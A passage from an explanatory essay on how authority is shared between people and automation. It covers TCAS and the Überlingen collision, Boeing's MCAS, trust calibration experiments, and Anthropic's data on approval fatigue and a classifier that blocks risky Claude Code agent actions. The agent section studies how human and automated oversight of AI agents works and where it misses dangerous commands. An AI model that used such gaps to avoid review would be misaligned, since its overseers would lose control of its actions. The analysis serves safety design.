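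The Air Force credits this system with saving more than ten pilots. In 2016, a student passed out in a hard turn over Arizona and dived towards the ground while their instructor shouted at them to recover. The aircraft recovered by itself. The student would have died if the system had only given a warning, or if it had returned every conflict to the human.

### Überlingen: two instructions at once

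Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which tracks other aircraft through their radio transponders. At high altitude, it alerts the crew to a possible conflict about 48 seconds before the closest approach. At about 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate so that one climbs and the other descends.

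On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were converging at right angles at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. According to the official German investigation, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), a single controller in Zurich was handling both while also guiding a late arrival from another workstation. A colleague was resting, a practice managers had tolerated on quiet nights for years. Maintenance had disabled the phone lines, as well as the visual alarm, which would have flagged the conflict two and a half minutes before the collision.

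| Seconds before collision | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both start to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear |
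| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board |

A co-pilot on the Tupolev, who had no official duties on that flight, pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then told them the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. The controller's instruction to descend had come first, the crew had already begun to follow it, and the controller's repetition seemed to confirm it.

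The aircraft collided because the Tupolev crew followed the controller while the Boeing crew followed TCAS, though either authority alone would have kept them apart. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not also sent the Boeing down. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, says that the collision would also have been prevented if both crews had followed TCAS.

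TCAS could reverse its advice if a crew flew the wrong way, but only under conditions meant to prevent frequent reversals. One condition required the aircraft to be already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The aircraft were descending together, so they did not meet the conditions. A new version in 2008 allowed more reversals in this kind of vertical chase.

Before Überlingen, pilots had conflicting guidance on whether to obey air traffic control or TCAS. The Tupolev's manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, but it also prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS advisory. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) let pilots use their best judgement, although under training objectives it had circulated in 1997, they were to follow TCAS in such a conflict. Seventeen months before Überlingen, two Japan Air Lines jets had nearly collided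 in the same way when one crew followed a controller and the other followed TCAS. The crews could see each other's jets and swerved, but nine people were seriously injured.

ICAO changed its procedures from November 2003. The present rule, set out for the UK in the CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow an advisory at once, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot says the conflict is over. Pilots may disobey an advisory only if following it would endanger the aircraft. ICAO gives stall, wind shear and ground proximity alerts precedence over TCAS. It also warns that an aircraft the pilot can see may not be the one that caused the advisory, so seeing traffic is a poor reason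 to disobey.

This rule gives TCAS priority over the controller but still relies on the pilot to carry out its instructions. The BFU accepted in principle that the pilot should have the final decision, but pointed out that the pilot has nothing better than TCAS to base it on. The controller's information is even worse. Zurich's radar picture was updated every 12 seconds that night, and TCAS did not automatically send its advisories to controllers.

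Many pilots still don't follow the advisories correctly. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski used radar data from nine million flight hours over Europe and found that pilots correctly followed only 38% of advisories. In 58% of cases, pilots either did not follow the advisory or flew the opposite way. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder to pilots and controllers about the same study, puts the share flown the opposite way at 34%.

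Some of these pilots were probably slow rather than disobedient. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* analyzed 1,176 advisories that lasted more than eight seconds, and a climbing aircraft needs time to start descending. Compliance was much better after 12 seconds, but pilots still flew almost a third of the advisories incorrectly, even though the rule gives the automation the last word.

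Airbus therefore lets the autopilot fly the manoeuvre. Airbus says in *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023) that this avoids excessive or incorrect reactions by the crew, who monitor the manoeuvre and inform the controller. According to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*, all A350s and A380s have the function, but only about a third of A320-family aircraft and A330s were operating with it in September 2021.

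### MCAS: an automation that kept coming back

Pilots and automation can also apply opposing control inputs. Inagaki describes the 1994 crash of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya, in which the pilot accidentally ordered the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb. The pilot then tried to land by pushing the nose down, but the autopilot treated that force as a disturbance and countered it, so the pilot pushed harder.

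Boeing's 737 MAX had a similar conflict built into a function called MCAS. The aircraft's larger engines tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack, so MCAS automatically tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It worked only in manual flight with the flaps up, and it relied on a single angle sensor at a time. Pilots could counter it with thumb switches, but if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches.

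According to the final report by Indonesia's accident investigators (2019), the left sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high because of a calibration error that maintenance staff had not caught. After take-off on 29 October 2018, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

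The pilots' manual did not describe MCAS, so the crew had to deal with a function they didn't know about amid several other alerts. A different crew had flown the same aircraft the evening before with the same fault. They stopped the stabiliser's movements with two cut-out switches that disconnect its electric motor, and landed safely. The same switches were available on the later flight, but using them depended on recognising the problem.

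Pilots knew about the switches by the time of the second crash, on 10 March 2019. One angle sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 failed just after take-off, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The crew used the cut-out switches, which also disabled the electric trim they needed to raise the nose. They tried the manual trim wheel but could not turn it because the aircraft was flying too fast. Flight data indicate that electric power to the stabiliser was then restored, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

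MCAS did not take the pilots' corrections into account. Each time the Lion Air captain trimmed the nose up, it waited five seconds and activated again. Milli and colleagues propose a test for robots that treats orders the robot cannot explain as evidence against its own model. A system with a similar test might have stopped after the second or third correction.

The US Federal Aviation Administration approved a redesign in November 2020. It made four main changes:

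- **Sensing.** MCAS compares both angle sensors and switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- **Repetition.** It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high.
- **Strength.** It can never move the stabiliser so far that pilots cannot counter it by pulling back on the control column.
- **Knowledge.** Manuals describe it, and pilots practise dealing with a failure in a simulator.

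Two sensors can show that one of them is wrong but not which one, so the redesign stops MCAS when they conflict. If both sensors failed at the same angle, as two did on the Lufthansa A321, the comparison would detect nothing. The limits on how often and how strongly MCAS can act don't depend on detecting the fault, so they would still protect the crew.

### What separates the successes from the failures

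| System | Time for a human to decide | What it can do | Source of its information | Way out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency braking | About a second | Brake | Radar, camera or both | Accelerator or another deliberate action |
| F-16 ground avoidance | A second or two | Roll upright and climb | Position and a terrain map | Pilot can override |
| TCAS | About 35 seconds | Advise a climb or descent | Transponders, independent of the controller | Only if obeying is dangerous |
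| Airbus flight limits | Often seconds | Hold the aircraft within limits | Usually three sensors | Switching off computers |
| Original MCAS | Often longer | Push the nose down repeatedly | One sensor | Cut-out switches, then a wheel that could jam under load |
| Redesigned MCAS | Often longer | Push the nose down once per event | Two sensors that must agree | Pulling on the column |

Taking authority from a human is easiest to justify when the human has too little time left to act. The F-16 system and emergency braking intervene only at that point. MCAS also acted without the pilots' confirmation, but neither crew was close to a stall when it first intervened, so waiting for confirmation would have done no harm.

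A narrow action limits the harm from a false alarm. An unnecessary pull-up usually interrupts a fighter pilot for only a few seconds, and a driver can end an unnecessary stop. A single MCAS activation was also fairly narrow, since the pilots could reverse it. The danger came from repeated activations adding up, so limiting how often the automation can act matters as well as limiting how strongly it can act.

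Independent sensing helps only if the sources don't fail together. The Qantas and Lufthansa aircraft each had three angle-of-attack sensors and still pitched down on false data. Both crews survived and their aircraft still worked, partly because they had enough altitude to recover and the computers did not keep adding nose-down trim until the crews lost control.

An override has to work for a frightened crew in the conditions the fault has created. The Ethiopian pilots found the right switches but then needed more strength than they had. Pulling on the control column is a better override because pilots do it by instinct when the nose drops.

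Überlingen is an exception to this pattern. TCAS had little time, a narrow action and its own source of information, and its advice was correct, but it failed to prevent the collision because the people involved had not agreed in advance which instruction would take priority. These accidents are too few to show how much each condition matters, but they suggest that good automation with final authority can still fail if one crew knows about that authority and another doesn't.

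### Europe's levels of authority for AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI-based systems partly by how much authority the human user keeps. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning has three levels, each with two parts:

| Level | What the AI-based system does | The user's authority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1A | Helps to gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the user to decide | Full |
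| 2A | Carries out tasks that the user directs (cooperation) | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision, working with the user towards a shared goal (collaboration) | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with the user stepping in when alerted | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

The paper's detailed guidance covers only levels 1 and 2. It applies to AI, so most of the systems described above fall outside it, but comparing them with its levels is still useful. An AI version of the F-16's ground avoidance system would be hard to assign to a level. The pilot can override it at any time, which suggests level 2, but it matters most when the pilot is unconscious and cannot supervise it.

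A scheme based on agreement would also be hard to assign to one level, because its level would change during a flight. While the pilot and the automation agreed, the automation would decide and act under supervision, as at level 2B. In a conflict, it would only advise the pilot, as at level 1B, and the pilot would regain full authority when they had the least time to use it.

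## Trust and attention under agreement and conflict

Giving a person the final say helps only if they notice a conflict and judge it well, and both depend on how much they trust the automation. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the automation will do its job. It doesn't always match reliance, which is the act of letting the automation's choice stand. A driver may distrust a steering controller but have no time to correct it, or trust it but steer anyway because they enjoy driving.

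How often people rely on automation does not show whether they rely on it wisely. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. On 30 yes-or-no questions, the AI is right on 20 and people follow it on 20. They get all 30 right if they follow it on exactly the 20 it got right, but only 10 right if they overrule it on 10 of those and follow it on all 10 it got wrong.

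People have calibrated trust when their reliance matches how often the automation is right in the situation at hand, not just how often it is right overall. In the two-judge model with independent errors, 1,000 cases produce 140 conflicts, and the automation is right in 95 of them (68%). Someone who followed it in a random 68% of conflicts would be right in about 79, while someone who always followed it would be right in 95. Doing better than that requires some way to tell which conflicts the automation is likely to get wrong. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) therefore looks at cases where a person's first answer conflicts with a language model's advice, and counts accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice as separate mistakes.

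People can learn when to rely on a machine if they find out who was right. In an experiment from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who saw the correct answers adjusted their reliance on a language model to its accuracy within a few rounds. But such feedback may be rare in practice, according to the paper. Financial or career advice can take years to prove right or wrong, and some historical or political questions never get a decisive answer. Without feedback, people need another sign of quality, and one they can always see is whether the machine agrees with them.

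### Agreement as a sign of quality

Someone who is usually right may reason that a machine that agrees with them must usually be right too. This works if their errors are independent and the cases they agree on resemble the ones where they need help, but often the cases they agree on are easier. Suppose a person and two programs all answer the same 950 easy questions correctly. On another 50 hard questions, each with two possible answers, one program is right 90% of the time and the other 20%, while the person can only guess. The person's guesses will match either program's answers about half the time, so the person will agree with each program on about 975 of the 1,000 questions and can't tell from agreement alone which program is better.

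People who judge a machine by how often it agrees with them also mark it down when it is right and they are wrong. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested how judging by agreement affects reliance. They asked 301 people, recruited online, to predict whether participants in real speed-dating events wanted to see their date again. For each case, people gave an initial answer, saw a machine-learning model's prediction and then gave a final answer. They never learned which answers were correct.

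For the first 20 cases, Lu and Yin chose ones that people in a pilot study had answered confidently and mostly in the same way. The usual answer was right in 14 cases and wrong in six. The researchers then set the model's predictions by hand, so that it agreed with the usual answer in 40%, 70% or 100% of cases, depending on the group. It was right in exactly 14 cases for every group:

| Agreement with the usual answer | Both right | Both wrong | Only people right | Only the model right |
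| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 8 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 70% | 11 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 100% | 14 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The 40% model could have helped people the most, because it was right in all six cases that most people got wrong. Someone who gave the usual answers but could always tell which answer was right when the model disagreed would have scored 20 out of 20 with this model, but only 14 with the model that always agreed.

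People then judged ten more cases, which Lu and Yin had chosen because people tended to be unsure about them. All three groups now saw the same predictions, but those who had experienced more agreement relied on the model more, and were more likely to switch to its answer when their first answer differed. The gap in reliance between the 40% and 100% groups was about half a standard deviation. Reliance rose with earlier agreement whether the model was right or wrong. People also rated the model that agreed with them as more accurate, competent and reliable, although it made the same mistakes they did.

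The effect largely disappeared when people received a little information about the model's accuracy. In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 cases that the model had been right in either 50% or 80% of them. This figure affected how much people relied on the model afterwards, while earlier agreement had no significant effect. When the model had been 80% accurate, people who had often disagreed with it tended to rely on it slightly more than those who had often agreed, though that difference could be due to chance. Lu and Yin suggest that the people who had often disagreed may have started to doubt their own ability.

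A third experiment varied how confident its 402 participants were when they agreed or disagreed with the model. Disagreement on cases they felt sure about reduced their reliance on the model, but only if they had also felt sure about most of the cases where they agreed. Lu and Yin warn that people who feel they lack expertise may therefore not be alarmed enough when a model contradicts them on something they do know. All three experiments used laypeople and a low-stakes task, so professionals might behave differently.

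### Controllers who received their own advice

Researchers have shown professional air traffic controllers their own past decisions disguised as machine advice. The aim was to study strategic conformance, which is how closely an automation's apparent way of solving a problem matches the person's. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) reports the first experiment, and *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes it in detail.

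Sixteen experienced controllers first worked by hand through short traffic simulations, each with two aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. About two weeks later, the controllers saw the same traffic, but Westin and colleagues had rotated the map and renamed the exit points to disguise it. This time, a supposed automated system recommended a change of heading or speed, and controllers had 15 seconds to respond. Half of the recommendations were the controller's own earlier solutions, and the rest were a colleague's different but workable solutions.

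The controllers accepted 75% of their own solutions (192 of 256) and 57% of their colleagues' (145 of 256). They also responded faster to their own, averaging 4.9 seconds compared with 5.9 for their colleagues'. Afterwards, they said they had not recognised any of the advice as theirs. They accepted more advice in busy traffic (75%) than in light traffic (57%), possibly because they had less time to evaluate it.

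The controllers also rejected a quarter of their own solutions. So even a machine that copied a controller perfectly might conflict with that controller fairly often, and some conflicts may show only that a person doesn't always solve the same problem the same way. In a follow-up with 14 controllers, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015), Westin, Borst and Hilburn found that the controllers' apparent consistency depended on the level of detail. Many kept to one general strategy, such as always sending the aircraft they moved behind the other one, but varied which aircraft they moved or which way they turned it.

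The follow-up gave weaker evidence that people prefer advice that resembles their own solutions. Nine trainees accepted 14 of 18 recommendations based on their own style and 12 of 18 based on a colleague's, a difference too small to mean much. Five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 recommendations of both kinds. In a questionnaire, two people in that part of the study said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. A system that counted their acceptances as agreement would have overestimated how often they agreed with it.

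In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (2022), Westin, Borst and colleagues tested advice from machine-learning models instead of replays. They gave 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden three types of advice: one matched the individual controller, one matched the group, and one ignored controllers' preferences and aimed for the best solution by set criteria. The type of advice again affected whether controllers accepted it and how much they said they agreed with it. They responded better to the optimised advice when it kept the aircraft about as far apart as they would have. The researchers had too little data to train a reliable model of each controller, so they built the individual advice from patterns in that controller's earlier solutions.

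Westin and colleagues propose using this effect to introduce new automation. The system would first give advice that matches the controller's own style and, as trust grew, move towards better solutions the controller would not have chosen. They acknowledge that conformance does not measure the quality of a decision and will sometimes reproduce human errors. Westin also warns that such systems can influence trust regardless of how well they perform, which makes building them an ethical question.

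Their proposal has the same weakness as giving automation more authority the more it agrees with the human. Controllers would learn to trust the system from advice that added little to what they already knew, then apply that trust to a different kind of advice. Accepting the new advice would help them if it was better, but their experience would have given them little practice in rejecting it if it was worse.

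### Following a machine that is wrong

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. It could help explain why controllers preferred their own solutions, though they may also have had good reasons for them. Automation bias leads people to follow a machine even when other evidence contradicts it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes a weak form, in which people don't check readily available evidence, from a strong form, in which they know about the evidence and follow the machine anyway.

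An override button is little help with either form of automation bias. In the weak form, the person never forms a separate view, so no conflict arises. In the strong form, the person notices the conflict but gives way to the automation.

Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and others in which pilots dealt with a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist told some of them to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Although other cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist, 75% of the pilots using it shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist.

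Experience does not reliably protect people from automation's errors. In a 2023 study of mammogram reading by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions from a computer made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate, and the less experienced ones were more likely to follow the suggestions. But in a 1998 study by Mosier's group, experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that the automation had not flagged.

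Conflicts can lead people to underestimate a good machine, much as they may overestimate a bad one that agrees with them. Jovchevski and colleagues note that people often reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperforms them. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. The arbiters in London who dismissed correct AI flags among many false ones may have had a similar reaction.

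### What the Delft drivers felt

The drivers in the Delft simulator could feel agreement and conflict through the steering wheel. Each made eight automated drives, four with shared control and four with traded control. Under traded control, pushing on the wheel disengaged the automation. After each drive, they rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including statements about whether they had enough control and whether the car had understood their intentions.

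George and colleagues found that drivers rated the car as understanding them less when their torque opposed the automation's (β = −0.34, where β is the slope of the relationship). The car did not adapt to the driver, so drivers who felt understood were responding to how little it resisted them. George and colleagues suggest that designers could create this feeling by tuning the forces on the wheel, without making the car more intelligent.

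Drivers took 1.33 standard deviations longer to react to the automation's errors under traded control than under shared control. George and colleagues had expected this, because shared control keeps the driver continuously involved in steering. One driver said that being physically disengaged from the wheel under traded control made them feel less responsible.

George and colleagues had predicted that drivers who reacted quickly would feel more in control, but slower reactions went with a stronger sense of control (β = 0.24). They suggest that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which may feel more like being in control. They doubt that drivers who felt in control became complacent and reacted late, because under shared control drivers tended to feel more in control but also reacted faster.

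Complacency is still possible despite the comparison between modes. The slope of 0.24 comes from a model that already accounts for mode, so it describes differences between drives in the same mode. Shared control could make everyone faster while the drivers who felt most in control were still the slowest within each mode. Either way, a driver's sense of control was a poor guide to how quickly they would correct the car.

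Drivers whose cars strayed further from the automation's planned path tended to report more trust in it (β = 0.24), the opposite of what we would expect if agreement always raised trust. George and colleagues explored many relationships without correcting for the number of tests, so this one may be a coincidence. It could also mean that drivers trusted a car more when it let them take the path they wanted.

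### How agreement, trust and inattention reinforce each other

When people see automation agree with them repeatedly, they may trust it more and check it less. Someone who checks less also objects less, so the automation appears to agree with them even more. The two-judge model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the person forms their own judgement in only some cases and accepts the automation's answer in the rest. The automation is wrong in 500 of every 10,000 cases throughout:

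| Cases the person judges for themselves | Agreement rate | Conflicts | Automation errors that cause no conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 86% | 1,400 | 50 |
| 50% | 93% | 700 | 275 |
| 10% | 98.6% | 140 | 455 |

As the person stops checking, the agreement rate rises from 86% to 98.6%, and nine times as many errors pass without a conflict. A scheme that measured only agreement would give the automation more authority even though it had not improved, and the person would then see even less reason to check. When the person checks half the cases, the agreement rate is the same as for the earlier pair with shared errors, so the rate alone cannot show whether two judges make the same mistakes or one of them is checking less.

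The evidence supports parts of this loop better than the whole. Lu and Yin showed that agreement can increase reliance, and studies of automation bias show that people sometimes accept errors they could have caught. But neither followed people long enough to see each change cause the next. Lu and Yin's second experiment also suggests that telling people how accurate the automation has been could interrupt the loop. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend tools that add friction to make people reflect before they accept a recommendation.

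Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". When designers automate most of a job, they leave operators with the parts they could not automate and the tiring task of monitoring the machine. Operators no longer practise the skills they will need in a rare emergency. Automation can therefore increase the training they need.

Shifting authority to the automation when it agrees with the driver makes the loss of practice worse. The driver stops steering on stretches where the automation would have steered the same way, which are mostly the easy ones, where drivers keep up their feel for the wheel and the road. At the first conflict, the driver has to take over the hardest part of the drive without having recently steered the easier stretches.

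Skill can fade even among specialists. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of cases before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences between patients or in workload could explain some of the fall.

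### Growing permissions for AI agents

AI agents can take actions, such as running programs or changing files, as well as answer questions. Their users can decide how much authority to give them. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally required approval before each such action by default, but users could let it approve its own actions.

According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

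Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise as they gain experience, from checking each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That would be healthier than the loop, because people would trust the agent more without ceasing to pay attention. But people who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start, and those who disliked it may have left. Some may have changed a default setting because it annoyed them. The interruption rate also doesn't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions.

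Later data from the company are less reassuring about people who approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission. Most requests are probably harmless, so careful users would approve most of them too. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users still reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval.

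To test users' attention, Anthropic had an outside company run a study with 1,053 paid testers. At one point in each session, the text of a permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since most testers approved the command even early in a session. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, so they may have been less careful.

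Anthropic compared the testers with an automated check, a separate AI classifier that blocks actions it considers risky. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The results also show how little the human check would have added:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only about 5% of those it allowed. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, but they caught six. The numbers are small, but the testers seem to have been least helpful on the commands the classifier missed, where a second opinion mattered most.

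On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making this classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Anthropic sells the product and ran most of the comparisons.

The new default resembles a scheme based on agreement, but with two AI systems in place of a human and a machine. As long as the classifier allows the agent's actions, the work continues without a person's approval. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve each action. By then, the user may not have followed the agent's work for hours. They might pay more attention to a rare request than to the fiftieth in a row, but they would also have more to catch up on before judging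 it.

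## Safety: how the scheme fails and how to test it

When a human and an automation decide together, harm can arise in two ways. They can agree on the wrong action, or they can conflict and the arbiter can choose wrongly or too late. The total risk is the sum of the two:

risk = (rate of agreed errors × average harm) + (rate of conflicts × share settled wrongly or too late × average harm)

The two-judge model shows why it helps to keep them apart. If the human wins every conflict, 1,000 cases produce these results:

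| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed errors | 5 | 40 |
| Conflicts settled wrongly | 95 | 60 |
| All errors | 100 | 100 |
| Times the human overrides the automation | 140 | 70 |

Both pairs make 100 errors, but a perfect arbiter could prevent 95 of them in one pair and only 60 in the other. Most safeguards also act on only one kind of harm, or turn one into the other:

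| Safeguard | Effect on agreed errors | Effect on conflicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better-informed arbiter | None | Fewer wrong decisions |
| Faster return of authority | None | Fewer late decisions |
| Cap on the automation's authority | None | Less harm before the human regains control |
| Separate sources of information | Turns some into conflicts | More to settle |
| Recording the human's choice first | Turns some into conflicts | More to settle |
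| Re-examining a sample of agreed cases | Finds some and shows how common they are | None |

Turning an agreed error into a conflict helps only if the arbiter chooses correctly. In the London screening study, arbiters dismissed most of the additional cancers the AI had flagged.

Counting overrides measures neither kind of harm. The pair with shared errors makes just as many errors as the other pair but has half as many overrides, so the count wrongly suggests an improvement.

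California no longer requires a similar count. Companies testing self-driving cars there had to report disengagements, including precautionary takeovers by the test driver. The reports that California DMV (2026) released in February covered more than 9 million miles of driving. But California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) says the department dropped the requirement because it gave no "meaningful safety insights". Under the new rules, which Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026) dates to 28 April, companies instead report takeovers in response to a failure that stops the system from driving reliably. The new count leaves out routine takeovers, but it still misses any failure that the test driver also overlooks, because no takeover occurs.

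### When faulty automation distorts the evidence

A system usually measures agreement while the automation is helping, so faulty help can change the measurement. Suppose a steering controller keeps turning too far left and then correcting itself. During each correction, the driver is also steering right, so both apply torque in the same direction. A torque-based index would register this as cooperation, even though the fault caused the agreement.

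In *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, Uzun and Yildiz (2026) argue that this weakness can affect any system that sets authority by what it measures during assistance, whether that is agreement, trust or workload. They study workload, which they define as the square of the pilot's control input plus the square of its rate of change. Their earlier method allowed assistance only while workload stayed within bounds calculated from the aircraft's actual motion. When a fault pushed the aircraft steadily off course, the bounds moved with it and the system kept allowing the faulty assistance.

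A simpler rule has the same problem. Suppose a system allows assistance as long as workload is within 20% of its level a minute earlier. A fault that raises workload by 10% a minute never breaks this rule, even though workload reaches 2.6 times its original level after ten minutes. If the system compared workload with its level before the fault, it would stop the assistance after two minutes.

Uzun and Yildiz therefore compare the assisted flight with what the pilot would have done alone:

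1. When the automation switches on, a computer starts to simulate the same pilot and aircraft without assistance, following the same target.
2. The computer calculates upper and lower bounds on workload from this simulation. The real aircraft's motion does not affect them, so a fault cannot shift them.
3. It also limits how far the real flight may deviate from the simulated one.
4. At each moment, it chooses the assistance closest to what the automation requested that keeps the flight within all these limits.

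The deviation limit is eᵀWe ≤ η², where e lists the differences between the real and simulated flights, W weights them by their effect on the pilot's control inputs, and η sets how much deviation is permitted. Step 4 always has a solution because switching the automation off never breaks a limit. Without assistance, the real flight settles back towards the simulated one. This holds only if the pilot can keep the aircraft stable alone, which Uzun and Yildiz assume.

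They tested the method in a simulation of an F-16 whose pilot had to follow a moving target for the aircraft's pitch, the angle of its nose. The pilot flew alone for ten seconds before the automation switched on. The table shows how much the automation changed the tracking error, compared with a typical error of about 3.5° for the pilot alone:

| Automation | Without the limits | With the limits |
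| --- | --- | --- |
| Working normally | −30.2% | −12.9% |
| Command drifts steadily | +13.8% | +0.9% |
| Command freezes | +7.5% | −0.5% |
| Command reversed | +61.9% | +11.1% |
| Command 35 times too strong | +76.7% | −13.3% |

The limits removed most of the harm from every fault. But when the automation worked normally, they also removed more than half of its benefit and altered its commands 58% of the time. Uzun and Yildiz see some value in limiting good assistance, because a pilot with too little to do may lose track of the situation.

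A mathematical model flew the simulated aircraft in place of a human pilot. The same model predicted what the pilot would do alone, so the prediction was perfect. Real pilots get tired and change how they fly, and the computer may lack information about their goals. A poor prediction could make the system block good assistance or allow bad assistance.

The method also assumes that unassisted flight is safe. The student who passed out in an F-16 in 2016 survived because the automation did something very different from what the student would have done alone. A tight limit on deviation from unassisted flight could have prevented that rescue.

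### Reducing the authority of degraded automation

Automation can also keep working but perform badly, for instance because of a faulty steering motor. *Human-Machine Adaptive Shared Control for Safe Automated Driving under Automation Degradation* (Huang, Lv and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that predicts where the car will be half a second later under the automation's current commands. It then estimates the risk of leaving the safe part of the road or hitting another vehicle, and lowers the cap on the automation's authority as that risk rises.

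If a fault makes a command much too large or reverses it, the system replaces it with a fraction of the intended command. Suppose a fault turns an intended steering command of 4° into 20°. With the cap at 0.3, the automation contributes only 1.2° and the driver has to supply the rest.

In simulations, the car stayed in its lane after a fault added about 17° to the steering angle over one second. It also coped with a fault that added 3 metres per second squared to its acceleration. The driver was a mathematical model, which Huang and colleagues fitted to lane changes by five people. The model's average lag was 0.17 seconds, but the five people already knew what they had to do. A driver surprised by a fault would also need time to notice it.

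The system needs the automation's intended command as an input, so it can compensate for a faulty motor but not when the command itself is wrong. If the software has failed to detect a motorcyclist, a weaker version of its command may still lead to a crash.

### How long it takes to return authority

Suppose the automation's share of control has grown to 80% during a long period of agreement. When a conflict begins, the system takes 0.5 seconds to detect it and alert the driver. The driver takes one second to react, and authority takes another second to ramp back to them. In those 2.5 seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels about 35 metres. If the driver starts the conflict, they have already reacted, so detection and the ramp take only 1.5 seconds, or about 21 metres.

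Aviation tests have also allowed pilots one second to respond. In a test from the FAA's *ACJ 25.1329* (2022), the autopilot malfunctions during a manoeuvre and the pilot corrects it one second after noticing the effect. By then, the aircraft must not have exceeded certain limits, such as a 60° bank en route or 30° on final approach. One second would be optimistic for a distracted driver. If the driver needed five seconds, as drivers did in Maggi and colleagues' study, the total would be 6.5 seconds, in which the car would travel about 90 metres.

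A fault that develops gradually can also take longer to detect. The FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), its guidance on approving autopilots, distinguishes a "hardover", in which a control quickly moves as far as it can, from a "slowover", in which it drifts away from the correct position. The main concerns with a slowover are how long the pilot takes to recognise it and how far off course the aircraft gets.

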